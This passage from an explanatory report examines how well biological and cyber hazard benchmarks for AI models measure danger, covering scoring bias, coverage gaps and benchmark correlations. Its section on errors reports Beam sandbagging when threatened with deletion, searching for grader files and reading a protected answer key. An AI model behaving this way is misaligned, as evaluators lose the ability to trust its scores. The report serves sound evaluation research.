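The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives such a result for Beam, an open model developed by Reflection, which scored 62.4 percent on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. Scores in the comparison ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 percent, and GLM-5.3, another open model, scored highest. The formula for even guessing puts the share of questions answered without guessing at about half for Beam and about 71 percent for GLM-5.3. With 408 questions, Beam's score could vary by about 5 percentage points either way depending on which questions were chosen, so its gap with GLM-5.3 is real, but its gap with the lowest-scoring model may not be.

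The questions are multiple choice, with four options each, so they don't show whether the model would help someone in conversation or could combine its knowledge in a task with many steps.

These are all reasons why a high score might not mean danger. Reflection also needs evidence that the danger is low, because it rates Beam's chemical risk as "Limited," the lowest level of concern its report describes. Li and colleagues' argument about low scores does little to support that rating, since Beam's 62.4 percent is far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Reflection mainly argues that Beam has no more knowledge than open models people can already download, so releasing it adds little risk. It also cites an outside evaluation and the practical barriers to misuse.

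The comparison is reasonable if the test treats all the models alike, but it may not. Reflection used WMDP's usual scoring method, which takes the answer letter the model rates most probable, so the models could not reason first. This may understate what a model built for reasoning can do, and by a different amount for each model. Reflection also concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science." WMDP can't support that claim because it leaves out the most sensitive knowledge, so a model that knew much more than public science would get no extra points.

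### Errors and their direction

The bias *b* can come from several sources, some of which make a model look safer than it is and others more dangerous.

| Source of error | Effect on the score | How an evaluator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Down | Count them separately from wrong answers |
| Weak prompting or tools | Down | Vary the prompts, tools and time limits and see whether the score rises |
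| Answer-format faults | Down | Read a sample of the answers marked wrong |
| Deliberate underperformance | Down | Read the model's reasoning; look for scores below chance, or far below its scores on related subjects |
| Leaked questions | Up | Compare with unpublished questions of similar difficulty |
| Shortcuts in the answer options | Up | Delete the question and see whether the model still picks the right option |
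| Seeking the scorer | Up if it works, down if the model misjudges what the scorer wants | Log the model's file searches and read its transcripts |

Errors that lower scores damage a question set most, because they produce false reassurance. In the first invented example, 2 of the 100 capable models scored low. If refusals and other faults raised that number to 10, the probability that a low-scoring model could give serious help would rise from 1 percent to 5 percent.

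Refusals are rare on WMDP, whose questions are fairly harmless. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that the open model gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6 percent of the biology questions and 1.7 percent of the chemistry questions. The model refused between 3 and 4 percent of Meta's private questions about work with biological agents. Taking the most probable letter as the answer avoids open refusals, because it yields an answer even when the model would have declined to give one.

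Tests with written answers have no such remedy. Beam refused 4.9 percent of the questions on World-Class Biology, a set of advanced research problems. Leaving them out raised its accuracy from 37.9 to 39.8 percent and its rank among 13 models from eighth to sixth, but this correction means that each model is graded on a slightly different set of questions. Refusals can also be hard to recognize in agent tasks. Meta saw gpt-oss-120b describe in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it, and suggests that this may partly explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges.

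**Weak prompting** made a modest difference in Meta's biology tests. Meta tried six system prompts, which are instructions given to a model before a question, on four sets of questions. Code World Model's score on a test about human pathogens varied from 28.9 to 34.0 percent. Three long prompts, one of which told the model to act as a panel of three world-renowned experts, did worse than no prompt on every set. An evaluator therefore can't assume the most carefully written prompt draws out the most ability.

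Agent tests leave more room for this error because the model depends on a harness, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. Reflection tested Beam on 50 hacking challenges using a harness not tuned for cybersecurity, and accepts that a stronger one could raise the score materially. It still considers Beam's ability clearly limited because the model's success rate fell steeply from the medium to the hard challenges. This is plausible, but rerunning the hard challenges with a better harness would test it directly. The same doubt applies to "The Last Ones," where a model that stops halfway may lack the skill, the right tool or enough tokens.

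Answer-format faults are easier to fix once someone looks for them. Meta found that Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model sometimes gave badly formatted multiple-choice answers, so it used another language model to extract the intended choice before scoring. Reflection found that the instructions for three biology tests marked the answer's place with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring software treated their answers as missing, so Reflection removed the symbol for every model before scoring.

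A test score also depends on how the evaluator counts broken attempts. On a DNA-design task, Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82 percent. Reflection excluded two more attempts in which Beam repeated faulty commands until time ran out. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 77 percent. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator states it, but someone who has the model for an afternoon would see those two attempts as failures.

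Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other. Reflection tested for it by telling models that they would be deleted if they showed advanced knowledge. Beam sandbagged often enough to study, and a second model that read its output identified the behavior with high accuracy. The same threat produced too little sandbagging in GLM-5.3-Flash to measure.

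The result shows that a monitor can catch sandbagging when the model has an explicit motive and writes out its reasoning. It doesn't show that Beam underperformed on the hazard tests, where nobody made such a threat. The monitor would be of little use on the WMDP chemistry questions, because scoring the letters directly leaves no reasoning to read. Evaluators can examine the model's internal activity instead. Li and colleagues removed knowledge from models, then trained a simple classifier on their internal activity to see whether the right answers were still there. The classifier did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the models were not merely hiding the answers.

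**Leaked questions** are a risk for any public benchmark, since a developer may unintentionally train a model on the answers. Some companies avoid this by keeping their tests private, as the security firm Irregular does with the challenges Reflection used. WMDP's questions have been online since 2024. Testing a new model on a fresh set by the same writers would show how much of its WMDP score comes from memory.

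**Shortcuts** have a similar effect and are easier to measure. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the answer options from WMDP's biology section without the questions. All three picked the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions (32 percent), compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed evenly and independently. The study recommends using the remaining 868 questions. Some of the 405 may reflect knowledge, because a model that knows biology can sometimes spot the only true statement among four. But models also use test-taking tricks. In the 2024 study that counted the longest options, a small model called gemma-2b-it tended to choose "All of the above" wherever it appeared, and that option is usually correct in WMDP.

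Agent tests need an equivalent check for credit a model hasn't earned. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. Running a do-nothing agent before the real ones is an easy way to find such faults.

**Seeking the scorer** happens when a model works on the grading instead of the task. On the DNA-design task, Beam searched its workspace for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing useful, so the search did not inflate its score. On a related task, Beam assumed that the evaluator would check only one part of its answer, neglected the rest, and received little or no credit. In a separate audit, it worked out the answers itself, then read a protected answer key, and submitted the answers it already had, so the final score alone would not have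 revealed that it had read the key.

### Repeated runs and what they can support

Repeating a test reduces only the random part of its measurement error. Reflection ran each automated biology test three times. Meta repeated its shorter tests more often, running a 100-question test on human pathogens seven times and WMDP's much longer biology section once.

Meta computed its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It drew questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it had as many as the original. For each question, it drew from the model's recorded runs in the same way, then averaged the scores. It did this 1,000 times and used the spread of the averages to calculate a 95 percent interval. Code World Model scored 31.2 percent on the pathogen test, plus or minus 7.8 points, and 78.1 percent on WMDP biology, plus or minus 2.3 points.

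The interval reflects chance in both which questions are on the test and how the model happens to answer on a given run, as Meta points out. More runs reduce only the chance variation in the answers. The pathogen result still had a wide interval after seven runs because 100 questions are a small sample of what someone could ask. Reporting the two sources of variation separately would show an evaluator whether to add more runs or more questions.

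Neither part includes bias. Scoring the same model by its most probable answer letter should give nearly the same WMDP result every time, which makes the test very reliable. But shortcuts in the answer options will inflate the result every time.

Attempts at a long task are expensive, so evaluators often have only a few. Suppose a model finishes "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 independent attempts. The observed rate is 30 percent, but other true rates could easily produce the same result. The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

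$$\sum_{k=3}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k} = 0.025$$

The lower end of the range for the model's success rate, *p*, is about 7 percent. The upper end, the rate at which three or fewer successes would occur 2.5 percent of the time, is about 65 percent. The evaluator can say that the model is able to finish the attack and that its success rate is probably between 7 and 65 percent.

Three successes in ten attempts may be enough for a decision about safeguards. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success, and even with a true success rate of 7 percent, the chance of at least one is about half. The same result is much less useful for ranking models. A second model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts looks twice as good, but two models with the same true rate of 45 percent would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

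A few failures are only weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, an evaluator would need about 370 failures in a row, which could take 37 billion tokens at 100 million tokens per attempt.

Evaluators also have to say whether they report an average or the best of several attempts. On the task where Beam misjudged the grader, it averaged 27.9 percent and ranked eleventh of 13 models. When only its best of three attempts at each problem counted, it scored 51.6 percent and ranked fifth. Meta justifies its best-of-ten rule for hacking challenges by noting that real attackers can try again. The average better indicates what a person would get from a single try.

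When people or language models grade the answers, they also add random error. Raw agreement between graders can mislead, because two graders who each pass 90 percent of answers at random will agree 82 percent of the time. Researchers therefore use statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic, but he chose the papers to illustrate particular failings, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Some tests don't need graders, because software checks for a hidden string or a letter from A to D.

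Reflection checked the language model that it uses to classify refusals. The model matched the majority of three human raters on 91.5 percent of 600 responses, and scored 0.8 on an agreement scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. This check covers only the grading, and as Caban notes, graders can agree perfectly about answers to a task that misrepresents the real one.

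## Checking what the tests leave out

A test can misrepresent a real attack by omitting the stage at which most attackers would fail. To look for such gaps, an evaluator lists the parts of the construct and marks which ones the test samples. To complete this content-validity check, the evaluator also looks for irrelevant material in the test and examines how the score combines the parts. All of this requires little more than the test and a written definition of the construct, so the evaluator can do most of it before running a model.

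### What the biology benchmarks cover

In June 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of biological evaluations at eight developers. Ho and Berg found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information about whether they had run any. Meta reported testing Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Benchmarks, meaning closed questions that software grades, made up around 40 percent of the biological evaluations at Anthropic, 50 percent at OpenAI and 80 percent at Google DeepMind.

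Those percentages are based on few evaluations: ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also depend on what counts as one evaluation. Ho and Berg treated four parts of one benchmark as a single evaluation, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 54 percent.

Outsiders can read sample questions from a public benchmark, but they can't check the content of most other evaluations. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people planned, with or without the model's help, how to acquire a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. That would be 125 percent, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100, and Anthropic published neither the range nor the scoring rubric. Ho and Berg accept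 that a rubric might reveal something dangerous, but the range of possible scores would hardly help an attacker.

The three most common public benchmarks were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

**WMDP** has the broadest coverage of the three, but it is uneven. Li and colleagues wanted questions on every stage of a biological attack. They list topics for forming the idea, building the agent and testing it, but none specifically for design. They cover release only through historical cases, because they judged other material on releasing a pandemic agent too sensitive. A model that knew nothing about release beyond those cases would therefore lose few points.

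Li and colleagues also write that the topics for the building stage are mostly knowledge a low-skilled person can easily find online. If uplift is measured against a comparison group with web search, correct answers to those questions are poor evidence of uplift, because the group can find the same facts. The historical questions have a different weakness, because a model can answer them by knowing history. Ho and Berg think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, perhaps because the benchmark's makers also needed it for research on removing knowledge from models.

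LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as interpreting figures, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. These are general research skills, and none of the questions are specific to weapons. For the protocol questions, FutureHouse inserted errors into published protocols, and the model has to find them. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could look up the correct version.

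VCT, a test from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, often with a photograph or other image to interpret. The questions are meant to be ones that a web search wouldn't answer and that depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers rarely write down. In the version SecureBio recommends, the model must pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, so guessing adds little to the score. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8 percent.

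Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other two. That seems right under a definition based on helping novices, since a novice is likely to give up after a failed experiment. But VCT covers only one kind of help, and an evaluator can narrow it further. Meta used only the 101 questions without images for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, so its results don't show whether the models could diagnose a problem from a photograph.

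By the time of the review, models scored near the maximum on most public biology benchmarks, but not on VCT. Anthropic had called VCT saturated because its model beat the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the best known score was still below 50 percent.

### Hands-on skill and access to facilities

None of these benchmarks requires anyone to handle a sample. Ho and Berg note that the tests therefore miss physical skill, which people acquire by doing experiments, and barely measure access to facilities. Skeptics of AI-enabled bioweapons regard both as major barriers. A well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. Uplift trials in which people write plans have the same gaps.

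Ho and Berg suspect that skeptics overrate hands-on skill at least somewhat. Expert virologists discussing the risks of synthetic viruses treat it as important, but not clearly more important than the other barriers. Some tacit knowledge also isn't physical, such as knowing which of five possible causes probably ruined an experiment. A model can put that kind of knowledge into words, so a high VCT score should worry someone who believes that tacit knowledge in general is the obstacle. Many people also already have access to facilities, legally or otherwise.

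A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), gives the physical barriers more weight, mainly because of laboratory trials with novices. Such trials are better evidence on this point than expert opinion or a benchmark, because they record what people manage to do.

How much the gaps matter depends on the attacker in the definition. A novice working alone needs both the skill and the laboratory, so a written test covers only a small part of what that person lacks. A trained virologist with a job in a suitable laboratory already has both, and may lack only a plan or the solution to a technical problem. VCT therefore has better content validity for the virologist than for the novice. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different groups of users, with separate measurements of finding information, planning,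 troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. WMDP mostly measures finding information, VCT mostly measures troubleshooting, and neither measures physical work.

Tests can leave out relevant AI tools as well as parts of the attack. Ho and Berg looked mainly at tests of language models. Specialized tools that predict or design proteins may matter more for the most severe outcomes, since they could help someone change a pathogen and not just copy one. Testing a language model alone doesn't show what a person could do with both kinds of system.

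Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations provided no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They also thought the tests were too limited to rule this out, so they largely supported Anthropic's decision to add safeguards as a precaution.

### Tests that ask for work instead of answers

Newer tests fill some of the gaps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can use software tools to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together, disguise fragments so that a supplier's safety screening would miss them, and write a program for a liquid-handling robot. Software checks the results. Each of the three tasks corresponds to a step toward obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover every step. Completing every step would still produce only DNA, and making a weapon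 from it would take further work.

Liu and colleagues report that all eight models they tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks. That can't be true of all eight on the screening task, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of it. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the time, so its score there is based on very few answers.

The human scores also need careful interpretation, because the experts made mistakes in programming as well as in biology. They had a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They averaged 33 percent on designing fragments, 22 percent on evading screening and 20 percent on programming the robot. The models' lead over them is therefore partly a lead in programming. Programming belongs in the construct if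 the threat is an attacker with a laboratory robot, who needs a working program, but not if the attacker works by hand.

In a further check, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a real robot, which assembled the intended DNA in all three trials. A person ran the programs and passed error messages back to the model, in a laboratory that already had the robot and reagents. The trials show that the model's programs work in a real laboratory, but they don't test whether a novice could obtain or operate the equipment.

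Meta's private question sets follow the steps of an attack more closely than most public ones. Outside experts listed the laboratory work involved in acquiring, producing and processing a biological agent, including storage and transport, then wrote questions about less harmful agents with similar properties. Their list doesn't include release. Meta writes that its biology tests cover only two broad areas, knowledge and experimental design, and leave out some capabilities that could help in practice.

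| Test | What it asks for | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Facts about most stages of an attack | The most sensitive topics, release apart from historical cases, practical work |
| LAB-Bench | General research tasks on paper | Anything specific to weapons, practical work |
| VCT | Fixing failed virology experiments | Bacteria and toxins, obtaining materials, release, practical work |
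| ABC-Bench | Three computer tasks on obtaining and assembling DNA | Everything after the DNA, most practical work |
| Meta's private sets | Answers about acquiring, producing and processing agents | Release, practical work |

Using all five would cover more than any one of them, but none has a novice do the physical work, and none covers the release of a modern agent in any depth. The gap on release is partly deliberate, since good questions about it could themselves be dangerous.

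### Points for something else

A test also fails on content if models can earn points through shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* counts 405 WMDP biology questions that three models answered correctly from the options alone. It also reports that models score much higher on those questions than on the rest, so the choice of questions can change the verdict on a model.

But discarding all 405 may go too far. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, the question is probably about recycling, and a model that infers this and picks the can is using knowledge. The toolkit has the model write down the question it inferred, and a second model compares that with the real one. An answer counts as a shortcut only if the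 model chose the right option but inferred the wrong question. Running this check on the 405 would show how many should be removed.

Removing questions can also unbalance a test. If most of the 405 removed questions dealt with one stage of an attack, the shorter version would hardly test that stage. An evaluator should count the questions for each stage before and after the removal.

The evidence is weaker for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a method for removing knowledge from a model, and its analysis of guessing covers 28 questions. An attack meant to undo the removal raised accuracy on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21, compared with one of the other seven. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one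 time in 11, so it is only a hint of guessing. But some questions are plainly guessable. One is about what a setting in a software-testing tool does, and the answer is almost clear from the setting's name.

Some biology tests use DNA sequences instead of written questions. Chan and colleagues warn that models can solve some of these from simple statistics, such as a sequence's length or the proportions of its chemical letters, but cite no study. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) provides separate evidence. It covers five models trained on DNA and 57 classification tasks, such as recognizing the stretches of DNA that switch genes on. For each task, it compares a classifier trained on a model's internal representation of the sequences with one trained on counts of every six-letter fragment.

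The fragment counts outperformed the strongest model, NTv3, on 13 of the 57 tasks and the weakest, Evo2, on 52. To test whether the models used anything beyond the counts, Civale and colleagues rearranged sequences without changing any count. NTv3's accuracy fell on 53 of the 57 tasks, even after they retrained the classifier, so it does use the order of the letters.

Civale and colleagues used ordinary genomics tasks, not hazard tests, and did not train the DNA models further on each task, which might have improved the models' results. The control would still be easy to copy. An evaluator testing whether a DNA model can predict a dangerous property should run a fragment count on the same data. If the count scores as well as the model, the model's score is not evidence that it has learned anything deeper about the biology.

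*LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, uses longer protocols, which makes its troubleshooting questions more realistic, but its 400 DNA-sequence questions cover only 20 kinds of task. Biologists wrote 20 templates, and a program turned each into 20 variants. A model that has learned one template may therefore gain 20 correct answers, and a narrow confidence interval around the total score would be little evidence of how the model would do on a new kind of task.

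The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI system for biological analysis, finds that many of these questions reduce to fixed computations. This is acceptable if the attacker in the definition has the same software, but it is a problem if the score is meant to show biological reasoning. The report also finds that several design questions have more than one valid answer, and that the scoring can reject sound work because of its units or format. Bioinfoysis' developers have an interest in blaming the test for lost points, but independent biologists could check the disputed questions.

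### Which parts of a cyberattack the tests sample

WMDP's cybersecurity questions nominally cover all four stages of an attack. The most emphasized stage, finding weaknesses and preparing exploits, includes questions about reading code and interpreting data, but covers only very simple exploit-writing. For breaking in and keeping control, Li and colleagues drew on common hacking software, so those questions largely test whether a model knows what that software does.

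Capture-the-flag challenges sample skills and not stages. The problems in Cybench, for instance, come from areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is unusually frank about the gaps in Meta's own cyber tests. The tests underrepresent long attacks that require coordination, cloud systems, and targets that use deception. The models had only a command line and Python, but many real tasks require specialized tools. Meta also stopped each attempt after 15 minutes because it found that successful attempts usually finished well before then.

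The most serious gap is that none of Meta's tests includes a well-protected corporate network, even though the automated takeover of one is among the two cyber scenarios in Meta's own threshold. This probably made little difference for the four models in the report. They couldn't fully compromise a single practice machine even with hints, so there was little reason to expect success against a harder target. But if a model passed all of Meta's tests, the results still wouldn't show how it performs against security software or a defender who responds.

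"The Last Ones" fills one large gap by making the model connect many steps across a network. But the model starts with a foothold, so AISI doesn't test whether it could get into the network from outside, for example by deceiving an employee. The test also has no defenders. On a real network, security staff might disconnect a compromised machine or cancel a stolen password halfway through an attack, and a completed run doesn't show whether the model could then adapt or start again.

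Some omissions make the range harder than reality. A criminal can abandon a difficult network and look for an easier one, while the model has to attack the one AISI built. A person working with the model could also get it past a step where it is stuck. Because the range is a single network, even a perfect record on it wouldn't show how the model would do on a network with a different layout. Testing the model on several ranges, some with defenders, would answer more of these questions than further runs on the same one.

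### Why averages mislead

Most benchmarks report an average, which is reasonable for 20 unrelated skills but not, as the four-stage example of novice uplift showed, for a chain of steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 95 percent chance of success at each of four steps and a 5 percent chance at a fifth. Its average is 77 percent. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, its chance of completing all five is

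$$0.95^4 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$$

or about 4 percent. The average is also a poor guide to which improvements matter:

| Invented example | Average | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 95%, one at 5% | 77% | 4% |
| The four strong steps rise to 100% | 81% | 5% |
| The weak step rises to 50% | 86% | 41% |

A new model that perfects the four easy steps barely changes the danger. A new model that improves only the hard step makes success ten times as likely, although its average score is just 5 points higher than the first new model's. If the attacker can already do the hard step without help, the chance of completing the chain is about 81 percent even with the original model.

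Averages can also make a model look too safe when an attacker needs only one of several methods to work. If three independent methods each have a 20 percent chance of success, the average is 20 percent, but the chance that at least one works is about 49 percent. The evaluator therefore has to work out which steps the attacker must complete and which are alternatives before choosing a formula.

Retries complicate the calculation further, and the absence of defenders matters most when a model can retry. A model with a 5 percent chance at a step has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. If each failed try also carries a 10 percent chance of alerting someone who ends the attack, the chance of success falls to 33 percent. A company with good monitoring would want to know the second figure, but a cyber range with no penalty for alarms measures something closer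 to the first. In biology, a failed try can use up time and scarce materials, which limits retries in a similar way.

Meta's results on the ten practice machines show that models can complete many steps of an attack without completing the whole chain. In the best of ten attempts on each machine, the four models completed between 41 and 54 percent of the intermediate steps on average, but none of them took over a machine.

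### Reading the results on "The Last Ones"

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones." Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, although chance alone could explain the difference.

The two kinds of result answer different questions. An average of 16 steps sounds like half an attack, but several very different records could produce it:

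- If all ten attempts stop after step 16, the average is 16 and the model never takes over the network.
- If five attempts finish and five fail at the first step, the average is also 16, and the model takes over the network half the time.
- If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 implies a success rate of about 95 percent per step, and the model would finish about 22 percent of its attempts.

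The number of completed attacks is more useful for deciding on safeguards than the average number of steps completed. The average gives a routine network scan the same weight as reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program, so a model could complete several more steps without getting any better at the hardest part.

The average is still useful as a warning while no model can finish. A rise from 5 steps to 16 would show progress that a completion rate of zero would not. Its value as a warning depends on where the attempts stop. If they all stop at the same step, one improvement could get a model much further, perhaps to the end. If they stop at many different steps, the model needs to become more reliable throughout. Under the equal-difficulty assumption, a model needs a success rate of about 96 percent per step to finish 3 attempts in 10 and about 98 percent to finish 6 in 10, so a small gain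 in reliability can double the number of completed attacks.

An evaluator can separate these cases by publishing the step at which each attempt ended. But if a model always stops at step 16, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could do steps 17 to 32. Meta avoids this problem by supplying the correct result after a failed step, so the model still attempts every later step. AISI could do something similar by starting some attempts partway through the network, with the earlier steps already complete. Those attempts would show whether a model that stops at step 16 has one weakness or several.

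## Comparing hazard tests with one another

Once evaluators have run several tests on several models, they can compare the tests as well as the models. Two tests of the same ability should put the models in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). Researchers often measure this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

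$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 if the tests rank the models identically, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

In Meta's tests of Code World Model and three other models, the highest and lowest scorers on WMDP's cybersecurity questions swapped places on Cybench. That swap alone puts the rank correlation *ρ* between −0.8 and −1, so the two tests of cyber ability ranked the models in nearly or exactly opposite order. But four of the 24 possible orderings of four models give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six.

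Even with more models, a low correlation between the tests wouldn't show why they disagree. One test might be faulty, or knowing about hacking might be a different ability from doing it. The format might also affect the scores, since some models may be better at picking multiple-choice answers and others at using a command line.

### Separating subject from format

Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper offers a way to separate subject from format. They measured several traits by several methods each and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A hazard evaluator could treat biology and cyber ability as the traits, and multiple-choice questions and agent tasks as the methods. With invented numbers, the matrix might look like this:

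| | Biology questions | Cyber questions | Biology agent tasks | Cyber agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | (0.95) | | | |
| Cyber questions | 0.40 | (0.95) | | |
| Biology agent tasks | 0.70 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Cyber agent tasks | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation between a test and a repeat of itself. Among pairs that share a subject but not a format, biology questions and biology agent tasks correlate at 0.70 and the two cyber tests at 0.65, which is good evidence of convergence. Pairs that share neither subject nor format correlate at only 0.25 and 0.30. The strictest comparison is with pairs that share a format but not a subject. These correlate at 0.40 and 0.35, so format has some effect, but subject matters more.

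The same tests could produce very different patterns:

| What the pair shares (invented numbers) | Subject matters most | Format matters most | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Format only | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In the middle column, a model's score on biology questions predicts its score on cyber questions better than it predicts its performance on biology tasks. This could happen if some models exploit shortcuts, such as choosing the longest option, on every multiple-choice test they take. An evaluator who had two sets of biology questions and no agent tasks would miss the problem, because scores on the two sets would agree closely. The evaluator might then conclude that both sets measure biological danger. In the last column, the tests all rank the models by general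 ability, and the labels "biology" and "cyber" add almost no information.

Noise can imitate a format effect. If two abilities have a true correlation *r*, the correlation between the test scores will be about

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. Suppose the true correlation is 0.90, the question set has a reliability of 0.95, and the agent test, with only a few attempts per model, has a reliability of 0.50. The observed correlation will be about 0.62. The evaluator might blame the format when the agent test simply needs more attempts.

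The matrix also needs many models. ABC-Bench, the set of DNA-design tasks, compared eight. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.9. With 50 models, the range narrows to roughly 0.4 to 0.75. Both ranges assume the models are independent, but models from the same developer often are not.

A test of dangerous biology is easy to distinguish from a test of hacking because the subjects are so different. Comparing it with a test of harmless biology would be a harder and more useful check, because the most likely fault in a test of dangerous biology is that it measures ability in biology generally.

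### What 56 benchmarks measured

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a large-scale comparison of this kind. Jacobs and Wallach are coauthors, so the study comes directly from the fairness tradition. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 for safety properties such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding bias. They grouped the benchmarks under shared concepts, based on what each benchmark's makers said it measured.

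Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four more whose rankings seemed to reflect how well models followed formatting instructions. The instructions for one benchmark in the second group called for a one-word answer, but 52 of its questions needed two words, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

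For 37 of the benchmarks they also analyzed individual answers, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each question, and predicts the chance of a correct answer:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

For each pair of benchmarks, one set of predictions used a single ability per model, and another used a separate ability for each benchmark. Both sets were checked against answers that had been held back. If separate abilities predict those answers no better, the two benchmarks may measure the same thing.

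Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near zero or negative. The analysis of individual answers supported this, since allowing for separate abilities improved predictions more for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks.

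Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests, which is close to the "one general ability" pattern. Only summarization departed from this pattern.

The method can detect a real distinction, though. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that ranked higher on refusal benchmarks tended to rank lower on over-refusal benchmarks. The average correlation between the two kinds of benchmark was −0.42.

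Test format often mattered more than the concept being tested. Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared format and a shared concept each predicted the correlation between two tests, using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all but one of the refusal tests, and none of the other tests, used a language model as the grader, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the subject.

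The bias benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison. If they measured gender bias and racial bias separately, two tests of gender bias should agree more than the gender and race sections of a single test. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between sections of the same benchmark.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, also seems to measure reasoning. It asks, for example, who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure the developers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported at release, so an improvement in reasoning could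 have been mistaken for a reduction in bias.

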